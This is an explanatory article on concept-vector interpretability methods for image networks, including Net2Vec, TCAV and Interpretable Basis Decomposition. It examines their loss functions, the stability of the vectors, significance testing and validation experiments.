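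The formula in Fong and Vedaldi's conference paper has no logarithms. It multiplies α by the predicted probability for pixels inside the object, and 1 − α by one minus that probability for pixels outside. The preprint and their LaTeX source have the same formula, which rules out a typesetting fault at the publisher.

The missing logarithms are very probably a slip in the write-up, since the text calls the loss a binary cross-entropy, which by definition contains logarithms. The same formula also lacks a closing bracket. The definition of α sums the covered fractions over all training images without dividing by the number of images, whereas the supplement by Fong and Vedaldi describes 1 − α as a mean. The supplement also prints the loss for the classification probe with logarithms but without the minus sign.

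Implementing the printed formula literally, without the logarithms, would train a different probe. The slope of the loss would contain an extra factor, which is p for a pixel inside the object and 1 − p for a pixel outside it. For a pixel inside the object with p = 0.01, the slope before weighting would shrink from 0.99 to about 0.01, so the pixels with the worst predictions would have almost no effect on w. At zero weights, the extra factor is 0.5 for every pixel, so the first step would have the same direction with or without the logarithms, and the two versions would diverge later in training.

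Even with the correct formula, Fong and Vedaldi found training with the weighted loss difficult and unstable for small objects. They attribute this to the coarse grid of the deeper layers, but the weights may also contribute, because α is the same for every image. If an object that usually covers 1% of the image covers 5% in one photograph, the pixels inside it have about five times the total weight of those outside. The balance can therefore vary from batch to batch.

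Fong and Vedaldi train both probes for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. The segmentation probe uses batches of 64 images and a learning rate (step size) of 0.0001. The classification probe uses a learning rate of 0.1 that drops to 0.01 halfway through. Neither printed loss includes a penalty on w, so when the data are separable, only the end of training limits its length. In the segmentation version, a concept with 100 training images gets two batches per epoch, or 60 updates in total, while common concepts get thousands. The vector for a rare concept may therefore still be close to the mean difference when training stops.

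### Mean subtraction and unit length

After training, Zhou and colleagues subtract the mean weight vector of all the concepts from each concept's vector and rescale the result to length 1.

The rescaling is the easier step to justify. The length of a logistic probe's weight vector depends on how separable the examples are, how strong the penalty is and how long training lasts, none of which indicates how much a concept matters to a prediction. Zhou and colleagues write a class's weights as a weighted sum of concept vectors. A vector twice as long would need only half the coefficient to make the same contribution, so scaling every vector to unit length makes the coefficients comparable.

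Mean subtraction removes what all the concept vectors share. Suppose three concepts have the weights (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and here it is 0.64 for every pair. The vectors are this similar only because each contains (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the mean changes the similarity to −0.5 and leaves only the part of each vector that distinguishes it from the other two. The similarity is negative because the vectors now add up to zero, an effect that shrinks as the number of concepts grows. With 660 vectors of equal length, the average similarity between pairs would be about −0.002.

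The 1:20 ratio could plausibly produce such a shared component. Early in training, it pushes every probe's weights away from the average negative example, which is nearly the same for all concepts. Later steps shift most of this effect into the bias b, but some can remain in the weights if training ends early.

However, subtracting the mean vector w̄ changes the score for a patch to w·a − w̄·a. The second term is the same for every concept, so before rescaling, and leaving b aside, the concepts keep their order on any one patch. But it varies between patches, so the order of patches for a single concept can change. The adjusted vector is no longer the classifier whose accuracy the researchers measured. It also depends on the list of concepts. Adding 100 kinds of furniture would change w̄ and therefore the vector for "dog", even if the dog images stayed the same.

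Fong and Vedaldi use the weights unchanged for detection but adjust them before clustering concepts. They rescale each vector to unit length, then whiten the set so that every dimension has the same spread across concepts. Without whitening, a few channels with widely varying weights could determine most of the clusters.

### How much the vector varies

The mean difference shows how much a vector can change from one sample of images to the next, because its error has a simple formula. Let d be the difference that an unlimited number of images would give, and let T be the variance of a single image's activations, added up over all dimensions and assumed equal for both classes. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the expected squared length of the error is

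T/n₊ + T/n₋

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* finds, in both theory and experiments, that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images.

More random negatives reduce only the second term, though. Suppose T is 30 times the squared length of d, and a user fits the vector twice, with the same 30 positives but 30 new negatives each time. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.67. With 300 negatives per run, this rises to 0.95, but each vector's similarity to d is only about 0.69, because both runs contain the same error from the shared positives. Using 300 positives as well would raise the similarity to d to 0.91.

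Kim and colleagues' repeated runs measure the kind of agreement that reached 0.95 here. To see the other part of the error, a user would also have to vary the positives, for example by drawing a random subset for each run.

Randomness in the training procedure is easier to control. With an L2 penalty, the log-loss has a single minimum, so two runs on the same images give the same vector if both reach it, whatever the random seed. Without a penalty, or with a fixed number of epochs, the starting weights and batch order can affect the vector.

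Shared files can hide this variation. CSAILVision's *IBD*, the code released with the paper by Zhou and colleagues, comes with pretrained concept vectors for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places. Users have to delete these files before they can train their own. Those who keep them all work with the same vectors, so agreement between their results is not evidence of what a new training run would give.

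## What the fitted vectors show about how networks encode concepts

Fong and Vedaldi used their vectors to test whether single channels are enough to represent concepts. Most of their experiments use an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, so the percentages below are for a small network from 2012.

### Combinations against the best single channel

For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared the learned combination with the best single channel on validation images, using IoU for segmentation and accuracy for classification. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination matched or beat the best channel, from the first convolutional layer (conv1) to the last (conv5).

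| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combinations of channels also did much better than single channels for some concepts. They did up to four times as well even for colours, which seem simple enough for one channel to encode.

The paper's text reports failures for "around 10%" of concepts, which fits the classification column. In segmentation, however, the combination lost for 8.4% of concepts at conv1 and 24.3% at conv5 (about 166 of the 682 concepts with masks). The text does note that segmentation failures increase with depth.

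These failures reveal little about AlexNet. A single channel is a special case of a weighted combination of channels, so when the learned weights do worse than a single channel, training failed to find a better set of weights. This fits the earlier finding that most failures involved few training images or very small objects.

The classification column may overstate the advantage of combinations over single channels, though. For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi tried every channel and kept the one with the highest IoU on the training images. For classification, they took the channel with the largest absolute weight in the full probe and fitted a new weight and bias for it alone. A channel can have a large weight because it corrects for another channel, even if it is a poor detector by itself, as in the four-point example above. Another channel might therefore have done better.

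### How many channels a concept needs

To see how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi retrained the probe on only the conv5 channels with the largest absolute weights, gradually increasing the number of channels. In classification, most categories stopped improving by about 50 of the 256 channels. Scenes needed only about 15, and materials needed many more than scenes. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

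The channel counts only roughly indicate how widely the layer spreads a concept, because choosing channels by weight doesn't guarantee the best subset, and fewer might be enough. For materials and parts, segmentation got worse when the probe had more than 8 channels. This again suggests a problem with the training, since a larger probe could have set the extra weights to zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable optimisation on these difficult categories.

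They also counted how many concepts shared the same best channel, to test whether channels specialise. At conv1, about 15% of channels were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and about the same share were the best for at least 30 in classification. In nearly every layer, a substantial share of channels were not the best for any concept.

Some of this sharing is unavoidable because conv1 has only 64 channels. Channel 66 at conv5, which responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, is more informative. It seems to detect something real that has no single label in Broden, and "sheep" would describe it too narrowly.

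Single channels still help to explain the combinations. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi set negative weights to zero and correlated the weights with the channels' individual IoU scores. The correlation was significant for 47% of concepts at conv1 and 82% at conv5. Part of the increase may reflect the larger number of channels at conv5, which makes a weak correlation easier to detect. Still, the correlations suggest that a combination typically extends a few channels that are useful individually.

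### Self-supervised and newer networks

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on VGG16, GoogLeNet and five self-supervised AlexNets, which learned from signals such as sound or camera motion instead of human labels. Combining channels improved performance five- to sixfold in the self-supervised networks and two- to fourfold in the supervised ones. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks distribute Broden's concepts over more channels.

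A ratio can also be large because the starting point is low. A rise in IoU from 0.01 to 0.05 is fivefold, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.15 is only threefold but more than twice as large in absolute terms. The result shows that single channels are an especially poor guide to self-supervised networks, but not that these networks encode the concepts well.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, made the same comparison on newer networks, including the convolutional classifiers MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet and the object detector YOLOv5. Full Net2Vec vectors segmented objects best, followed by vectors reduced to 16 channels and then single channels. This order is the same as in AlexNet, at least for common objects such as people, vehicles and animals.

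The size of the gap is harder to compare with the 2018 results. Mikriukov and colleagues applied a sigmoid to each single channel and thresholded it at 0.5, so the mask covers every position with an activation above zero. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the top 0.5% of activations. The looser threshold probably understates how well a single channel can do. The 16-channel vectors are also at a disadvantage, because Mikriukov and colleagues set the other weights to zero without retraining the rest, whereas Fong and Vedaldi retrained the weights they kept.

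Labels for single channels can be unstable in newer networks. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeated Network Dissection's labelling many times and recorded how often each neuron received its most common label. The labels varied most on ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, and least on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

### Accuracy by layer

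Kim and colleagues used the held-out accuracy of their probes to estimate where in a network each concept becomes available. Probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects and people improved in the higher layers. This agrees with the AlexNet results, where performance generally rose with depth and colours were the main exception.

Newer work finds a similar order. *CE-FAM* (2025), which explains predictions by combining activation maps, reports that locating colours depends on lower layers, while other kinds of concept need the last two stages of the network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) labelled the channels of a ResNet-50 and found mostly textures in the early layers and more high-level concepts in the later ones. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025),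 Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues treat it as established that information about a concept improves gradually over several layers until it reaches an optimum.

Kim and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. A probe with 80% accuracy shows that a linear rule can reach 80% on that layer's activations, but a better rule may exist. Training on few images may not find the best linear rule, and no linear rule can detect a concept that depends on a combination such as "exactly one of these two channels is on". Low accuracy at an early layer therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent from that layer.

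Because Kim and colleagues flatten the activations, early layers are particularly hard to judge. In ResNet-50, a probe for an early block with a 28 × 28 grid would have to fit four times as many weights as a probe for the last block, from the same images. This difference alone could explain some of the improvement with depth.

Segmentation scores also depend on how fine the activation grid is. In Fong and Vedaldi's tests, GoogLeNet's last layer, with a 7 × 7 grid, scored below VGG16's 14 × 14 layer. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 × 14 grid scored above it. *Probing the Probes* found that a probe can reach high accuracy without capturing the intended concept.

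### The neighbours of "dog"

The vectors for two concepts in the same layer have one entry for each channel, so researchers can compare them directly. The usual measure is again cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Two concepts score high if their vectors have weights of the same sign on the same channels. For random directions in 256 dimensions, the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06, so even a value of 0.3 would be very unusual by chance.

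Fong and Vedaldi list the five nearest neighbours of "dog" at conv5 for each version of Net2Vec.

| Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|
| cat (0.81) | muzzle (0.73) |
| horse (0.73) | paw (0.65) |
| muzzle (0.73) | tail (0.52) |
| ear (0.72) | nose (0.47) |
| tail (0.72) | torso (0.44) |

They conclude that "dog" is near similar objects in segmentation and near its parts in classification. The lists support only the claim about classification, because three of the five neighbours in segmentation are also parts. The clearer difference is that "cat" and "horse" appear only in the segmentation list.

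The choice of negatives could explain this, although no experiment in the paper or since has isolated its effect. Few of the negatives in segmentation show other animals, so the probes for "dog" and "cat" can both rely on channels for fur, legs and faces. In classification, weights that respond equally to both animals reduce the probe's accuracy.

Whole-image labels could also make the vector for "dog" more similar to the vectors for its parts. If two concepts occurred in exactly the same images, their classification probes would have identical training data and, apart from randomness in training, identical vectors. Annotators mark muzzles and paws in pictures of animals, so these concepts share many positive examples with "dog". The same reasoning could also explain why the nearest neighbours of "bedroom" in classification are "headboard" at 0.90 and "bed" at 0.85. Headboards and bedrooms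 usually appear in the same photographs, even though they look different.

Retraining the "dog" classifier without any cats or horses among the negatives would directly test the first explanation. If the negatives are responsible, those animals should move closer to "dog".

### Vector arithmetic

Word embeddings, which represent words as vectors learned from text, are known for arithmetic such as "king − man + woman", which gives a vector near "queen". Fong and Vedaldi tried similar arithmetic with their segmentation vectors. The nearest concept to "grass + blue − green" was "sky", as expected, but the cosine similarity was only 0.17, meaning the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, at about 80 degrees.

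A cosine of 0.17 is also no higher than chance would produce. Among 679 random directions in 256 dimensions, the one nearest to a given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.19 with it. Concept vectors are not spread out randomly, so this is only a rough benchmark, but the size of the cosine does not support the analogy.

The ranking provides some evidence, since "sky" came first out of hundreds of concepts, well ahead of "patio" and "greenhouse" at 0.10. However, the list seems to leave out the concepts that went into the sum. If the three input vectors were at right angles, the sum would have a cosine of 0.58 with both "grass" and "blue", far above its cosine with "sky". Leaving out the inputs is common with word embeddings, but it makes the results look cleaner.

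The other three examples vary in quality. "Tree − wood" is nearest to "plant" (0.36) and "flower" (0.29), and "grass − green" is nearest to "earth" (0.22) and "path" (0.21). "Person − torso" is nearest to "foot" (0.12) and "hand" (0.10), followed closely by "grass" (0.09). Four examples are too few to estimate how often the arithmetic works. They suggest that subtracting a colour or material sometimes removes part of a concept's vector, but they don't show that the layer composes concepts by addition.

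### Comparing two networks

Fong and Vedaldi compare networks by how concepts relate to each other within each network. Researchers can't compare the "dog" vectors of two networks entry by entry, because channel 17 in one network has no special relation to channel 17 in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of channels.

For each network, the unit-length concept vectors form the rows of a matrix W. The product WWᵀ is a table of the cosines between these vectors, with one row and one column per concept, whatever the number of channels. The distance between two networks is the sum of the squared differences between their tables.

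Suppose network A has two channels and the vectors dog (1, 0), cat (0.8, 0.6) and car (0, 1). Network B has three channels and the vectors dog (0, 1, 0), cat (0, 0.6, 0.8) and car (1, 0, 0).

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| dog, car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat, car | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

Each pair occurs twice in the full table, so the distance is 0.80. Most of it comes from network A placing cats near cars. Rotating all the vectors of one network together would change every weight but none of the cosines, so differences that come only from how the network arranges its channels don't affect the distance.

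Fong and Vedaldi compared 24 tables for 501 concepts. Twenty-two came from the classification and segmentation versions of Net2Vec on 11 networks, and the other two came from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and Word2Vec, a set of word embeddings. The classification vectors of the self-supervised networks trained on tracking and sound differed most from the rest. Classification vectors were closer to WordNet and Word2Vec than segmentation vectors were.

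The agreement with Word2Vec is plausible if classification vectors reflect which things occur together, since word embeddings are learned from which words occur together. The WordNet result is harder to explain, because WordNet groups dogs with cats, as the segmentation vectors do. The distance measure may be part of the reason, because it depends on the overall level of the cosines as well as their pattern. Two networks that rank all pairs identically can still be far apart if one has higher cosines throughout.

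This approach also works only for concepts on a shared list. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) instead uses regression to predict a concept found in one network from the neurons of another. For images of volleyball, it found a concept in a ResNet-50 that a ResNet-18 lacked. The ResNet-18 neurons that came closest responded to the edges of nets and other grid-like textures, to athletes in indoor gyms, and to hands near a net.

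### One vector per image

All of these comparisons assume that one vector can represent a concept. If a layer encodes distant cars and close-up cars differently, a single "car" vector must be a compromise between the two. Mikriukov and colleagues looked for such differences by fitting a new vector for each image to separate the object's pixels from the background. They call each vector a local concept embedding, and they fitted 3,212 of them for 19 concepts from the COCO dataset, on three convolutional networks and three that use transformers.

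The method otherwise follows Net2Vec closely, but it starts from zero weights and uses the activations without the on-off step. It also keeps Net2Vec's segmentation loss as printed, without logarithms. Mikriukov and colleagues call this loss a pseudo-cross-entropy, point to source code for it, and note that it makes the optimisation non-convex. This is evidence against the earlier explanation that the logarithms are missing from Fong and Vedaldi's formula only because of an error in the write-up.

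In the convolutional networks, the local vectors reached an average IoU of 0.55 to 0.70 on the images used to fit them, depending on the layer. Mikriukov and colleagues then grouped similar vectors into clusters and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. Purity is 1 when every cluster contains a single concept.

| Network | Best purity on COCO | Best purity on PASCAL VOC |
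|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | 0.47 | 0.60 |

More than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept. Vectors for cars, trucks and buses were often mixed, partly because annotators had given the same region two labels and partly because "truck" covers everything from vans to semi-trailers. The car vectors from the object detectors formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. Those from the classifiers formed only the near and middle-distance groups, perhaps because ImageNet images mostly show objects close up.

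A concept can have a common direction even when purity is low, because each vector also depends on the background in its image. A search with the vector for a person holding a surfboard returned other scenes with water. The vectors for two people can differ because one stands in front of the sea and the other in front of a crowd, even if the layer encodes both people in the same way.

Segmenting other images is a fairer test. Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the local vectors for each concept, both overall and within clusters. The overall average did about as well as the 16-channel version of Net2Vec and worse than the full version. The cluster averages matched full Net2Vec or did slightly better, which is a small gain given that the comparison used the best-matching average from several clusters. For these common objects, a single well-fitted vector seems to lose little accuracy, but it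 does not show the differences between near and distant cars.

### Directions found without labels

Another way to test the assumption is to look for directions without naming any concepts first. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, rotated a layer's activation space so that each grid cell scored high on only a few of the new axes. They added a penalty for axes on which cells rarely scored high, because otherwise all the cells could score high on the same few axes. They used Broden only afterwards, to give each axis the label it matched best.

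They compared the resulting 512 axes with 660 supervised vectors, fitted by the method of Zhou and colleagues, on a ResNet-18 and a VGG16. The score S¹ amounts to the sum of the IoUs of all detectors, while S² counts only the best detector for each concept. If two detectors for "dog" have IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2 and one for "cat" has 0.1, S¹ is 0.6 and S² is 0.4.

The unsupervised axes scored better than the supervised vectors on S¹ but worse on S². On VGG16, even the original channels scored better than the supervised vectors on S¹. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that supervised methods are limited by learning only one direction per concept, whereas their own method can find several but covers fewer concepts as a result.

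The scores are inconclusive because the two kinds of detector are labeled differently. An unsupervised axis is given whichever label fits it best, while a supervised vector has to detect its assigned concept, however rare or small. An S¹ advantage could therefore arise even if every concept had exactly one direction.

Later work also finds many detectors with the same label. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in a ResNet-18. Of these, 407 passed Network Dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04, but they covered only 269 different concepts, including 165 scenes and 66 objects. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* examined a ResNet-50 in which more than 146 of 2,048 neurons had the label "dog". ImageNet includes over 100 dog breeds, so many of these neurons may detect particular breeds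 or parts that the coarse label doesn't distinguish.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also measured the angles between the supervised vectors, which averaged 85.7 degrees in the ResNet-18 and 88.2 degrees in the VGG16. They take this as support for the idea that interpretable directions should be at right angles. But random directions in 512 dimensions average 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of only 2.5 degrees, so even meaningless vectors would be expected to be nearly at right angles. The closest pair in the ResNet-18 is more informative. It was 45.5 degrees apart, about 18 standard deviations below the random average, so at least some concepts share much of their direction.

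## Using the vector to explain a prediction

A probe that is accurate on new images shows that a layer contains a readable signal for a concept, but the network's output may not depend on that signal. Suppose one channel responds to grass, and every weight from that channel to the next layer is zero. A probe can then detect grass from that channel, even though the channel has no effect on the prediction. *α-TCAV* treats the probe's accuracy as evidence about whether the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity of the output as separate evidence about whether the network uses it.

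Two of the 2018 papers propose ways to test whether a network uses a concept in its predictions. Kim and colleagues measure how a class's score changes when the activations move along the concept vector. Zhou and colleagues rewrite the network's weights for a class as a sum of concept vectors, which divides the class's score among the concepts.

### Conceptual sensitivity

The layers above the chosen layer turn its activations a into a score for each class. Let h(a) be the score for one class before the network converts the scores to probabilities (the logit), and let v be the concept vector, rescaled to length 1. Adding a small multiple ε of v to the activations changes the score by approximately

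h(a + εv) − h(a) ≈ ε ∇h(a)·v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the quantity that Kim and colleagues call conceptual sensitivity:

S = ∇h(a)·v

Suppose the vector for "striped" is (0.8, −0.6) in a layer with two channels, and the gradient of the "zebra" score for one picture is (2, 1). Then their dot product, S, is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a step of 0.1 along the vector raises the score by about 0.1. If the gradient for another picture is (1, 2), S is −0.4, and the same step lowers the score. The gradients can differ between pictures because the later layers are nonlinear.

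Conceptual sensitivity uses the same kind of derivative as a saliency map, but gives one number for the whole concept instead of one for each pixel. It uses the probe's weights as the concept's direction, and a different direction can reverse the sign of this number.

A positive sensitivity doesn't guarantee that the concept makes the class more probable. If a step along "striped" raises the score for "zebra" by 1 and the score for "tiger" by 2, "zebra" becomes less probable relative to "tiger".

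The derivative also describes only the effect of an infinitely small step. Suppose the class score is max(0, a₁ − 2) and a picture has a₁ = 1.9. The gradient is zero, so the sensitivity to any concept is zero, but raising a₁ by 1 would raise the score by 0.9. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the derivative with a step of fixed length, usually 10, along the unit vector and records the change in the class's probability.

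They compared the two measures on microscope images of lymph nodes. They had trained a network on images in which cancerous tissue had extra contrast, so the network could use contrast as a cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded the change in the prediction. Given two images, the fixed step identified the one whose prediction changed more 92% of the time. Conceptual sensitivity did so 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, the figures were 64% for the fixed step and 53% for conceptual sensitivity.

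These results are a reason not to use conceptual sensitivity to explain a single prediction. Kim and colleagues use it mainly to describe whole classes, for which the ranking of individual images matters less.

### The TCAV score

To describe a class, Kim and colleagues count the images whose sensitivity is positive:

TCAV score = (class images with S > 0) / (all class images)

If four zebra pictures have sensitivities of 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 to "striped", the TCAV score is 0.75.

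The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. One concept might have sensitivities of 5, 5, 5 and −0.1, and another 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5. Both get a TCAV score of 0.75, although the average sensitivity is 3.7 for the first and −1.2 for the second. A high TCAV score therefore means that the concept raises the class score for most images, but it doesn't show by how much. A concept with no effect has a sensitivity of zero for every image and gets a TCAV score of 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the class score.

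Kim and colleagues acknowledge that another measure could take magnitude into account. *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates how concepts affect the outputs of language models, uses the derivative itself instead of the count. But magnitudes are harder to compare between layers, because a step of length 1 is a larger change in a layer with small activations than in one with large activations. Rescaling the activations doesn't change the derivative's sign.

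At the last layer of many networks, the TCAV score for a single concept vector can only be 0 or 1. In a ResNet, for example, the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's averaged activations, so its gradient with respect to those activations is the same for every image. All the images in a class therefore have the same sensitivity to the concept. Intermediate scores can only come from averaging over several concept vectors.

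Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks trained on ImageNet. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others pointed to bias in the training data, such as the high relevance of "female" to the class "apron". For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to identify "arms" as the most important of the concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier visualisations of the class, which included an arm holding the dumbbell.

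Kim et al. also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, and its sensitivity to this sign is a plausible cause. The medical expert they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the sign less weight for grade 1.

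### Significance and the number of runs

To rule out meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues calculate a TCAV score for each of their repeated runs, typically 500, which differ only in their random negatives. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple testing, and they omit concepts that fail. In one GoogLeNet layer, for example, the test removed "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

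*Explaining Explainability* describes a common variant that replaces 0.5 with the average score of random vectors, which separate one random set of images from another. This average is often very close to 0.5.

More runs alone can make a result significant. The test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With 20 runs, t is 0.45, which is far from significant. With 2,000 runs, t is 4.5, which is very strong evidence that the average differs from 0.5. The difference is only 0.02 in both cases, so a small p-value isn't evidence that the concept matters much.

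A meaningless concept can also pass, because every run uses the same positives. Suppose the "concept" is 30 random photographs, and each run fits a mean-difference vector against 30 new random photographs. The average of the 30 positives differs from the true average by chance, and this error is the same in every run. If it raises the sensitivity of the class images by one standard deviation of the noise from the negatives, their sensitivity is positive in about 84% of runs. After 500 runs, the average score of 0.84 is about 20 standard errors above 0.5. The test has correctly detected a consistent effect, but the effect comes from the particular 30 photographs chosen rather than from a concept.

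Comparing the concept's scores with those of random vectors doesn't solve this problem if the test compares only averages. The random vectors come from many different sets, so their chance errors mostly cancel in the average, but the concept's error remains.

Pfau and colleagues found that the problem is serious in practice. They tested GoogLeNet on combinations of concept and class that should be unrelated, namely textures for "great white shark" and colours for "apron". The t-test found a significant effect in every case, so it screened out none of them. Some of these effects may have been real but tiny, since the researchers chose the combinations by intuition and a network could make slight use of an apron's colour.

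The proposed alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the example images, fits a new vector to them and calculates its score, then repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real vector's score. More repetitions make the p-value more precise but don't push it towards zero, because the test compares the real score with the spread of the shuffled scores, not with the error of their average. The false positive rate was 5% for colours and 13% for textures, and both fell to zero after a correction for multiple tests. These rates don't show how many real effects the test would miss.

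### Stable scores

Repeated runs make the TCAV score more stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives the example of a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and would draw different conclusions. Using more random images per run makes the vector more stable, but in most of the paper's experiments the variance of the score eventually stopped falling.

The paper attributes this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. If 40% of the class images have a true sensitivity of zero and similar gradients, even a tiny error in the vector makes their sensitivities all positive or all negative, and the score jumps by 0.4. Averaging the scores of several runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs, so the paper recommends many runs with a modest number of random images in each.

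*α-TCAV* challenges this advice. Splitting the images among several runs makes each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. The paper fits one vector to all the images and replaces the count with a smooth function of each image's sensitivity. The function is near 1 for strongly positive sensitivities, near 0 for strongly negative ones, and about 0.5 for those close to zero. One version is set to give the same average score as repeated runs, and its variance is about a third lower under the paper's statistical model.

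Another version divides each sensitivity by its estimated standard error and converts the result to the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For a sensitivity of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.4, the vote is 0.69 instead of 1. This accounts for uncertainty better, but it still doesn't measure importance, because with enough example images the standard error becomes so small that even a trivial positive effect gets a vote close to 1.

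The classifier also affects the result. *E-TCAV* (2026) compared vectors from a support vector machine with mean-difference vectors and found that the mean difference usually gave less variable scores and lower p-values. The paper counts lower p-values as an advantage, but they are one only if the network uses the concept, because a more stable vector also makes a chance effect of the positive examples look more significant.

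### The caption experiment

Checking an explanation requires a case where the correct answer is known. Kim and colleagues built one from pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written at the bottom. They trained four networks, each on a version of the dataset with a different level of caption noise. Without noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to classify the pictures by their content, their captions or both.

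Each network was tested on pictures without captions to find out which cue it used. A network whose accuracy stayed high could rely on the content, while one whose accuracy fell had depended on the captions. These results were then compared with TCAV scores for two kinds of concept vector. The positive examples for the image concept were pictures from the class, and those for the caption concept were pictures in which only the caption was intact and all the other pixels were shuffled.

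For cabs, all four networks relied more on the content and had a higher TCAV score for the image concept. For cucumbers, the networks varied. Accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept both rose with the noise level.

This is good evidence that TCAV scores can track what a network uses, because the researchers measured that use independently of the concept vectors. However, high accuracy without captions shows only that the content is enough for a correct prediction, and the network may still use a caption when there is one. The concepts were also unusually easy to separate, because a caption and a photograph of a cab appear in different parts of the picture and, unlike "striped" and "zigzagged", share hardly any visual features.

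Kim and colleagues used the same networks, but only those with 0% and 100% noise, to test whether people could tell from saliency maps how important the picture and the caption were to a network. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two types of saliency map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption on a scale from 1 to 10.

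People using the saliency maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 300 tasks, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so the result is consistent with chance and rules out all but a small benefit. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The two types of map never both led to the correct answer.

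The study shows that these maps were a poor way to compare two concepts, but it doesn't directly compare the maps with TCAV, because no participants saw TCAV scores. The tasks were also much harder than reading two scores. A saliency map marks important pixels without adding up their importance for each concept, so people had to judge by eye whether a few bright pixels on a short word outweighed many dim ones on a cab.

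### Writing a class as a sum of concepts

Zhou and colleagues call their method Interpretable Basis Decomposition. In its basic form, it applies to networks whose last step is linear. The network averages each channel of the final convolutional layer to get a vector a, and the score for class k is w_k·a + b_k. Since w_k is a direction in the same space as the concept vectors, they can approximate it by a sum of concepts:

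w_k = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_nq_n + r

Here the q's are concept vectors, mean-centered and then scaled to length 1. The s's are their coefficients, and r is the residual, the part of w_k that the concepts don't reproduce.

The method chooses concepts greedily. It tries every concept in the dictionary and keeps the one that leaves the shortest residual. It then tries each remaining concept alongside those already kept, recalculates all the coefficients by least squares, and keeps the best. Every coefficient must be positive, because Zhou and colleagues consider "looks like a sofa" easier to understand than "doesn't look like a bed". They also want few concepts, so that people can read the result.

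Suppose the weights for "living room" are (3, 2, 2), and the dictionary contains the unit vectors (1, 0, 0) for "sofa" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "cushion". The best coefficient for either vector used alone is its dot product with the class weights.

| Concepts | Sofa coefficient | Cushion coefficient | Residual | Residual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa only | 3 | – | (0, 2, 2) | 2.83 |
| Cushion only | – | 3.4 | (0.96, −0.72, 2) | 2.33 |
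| Both | 1.5 | 2.5 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |

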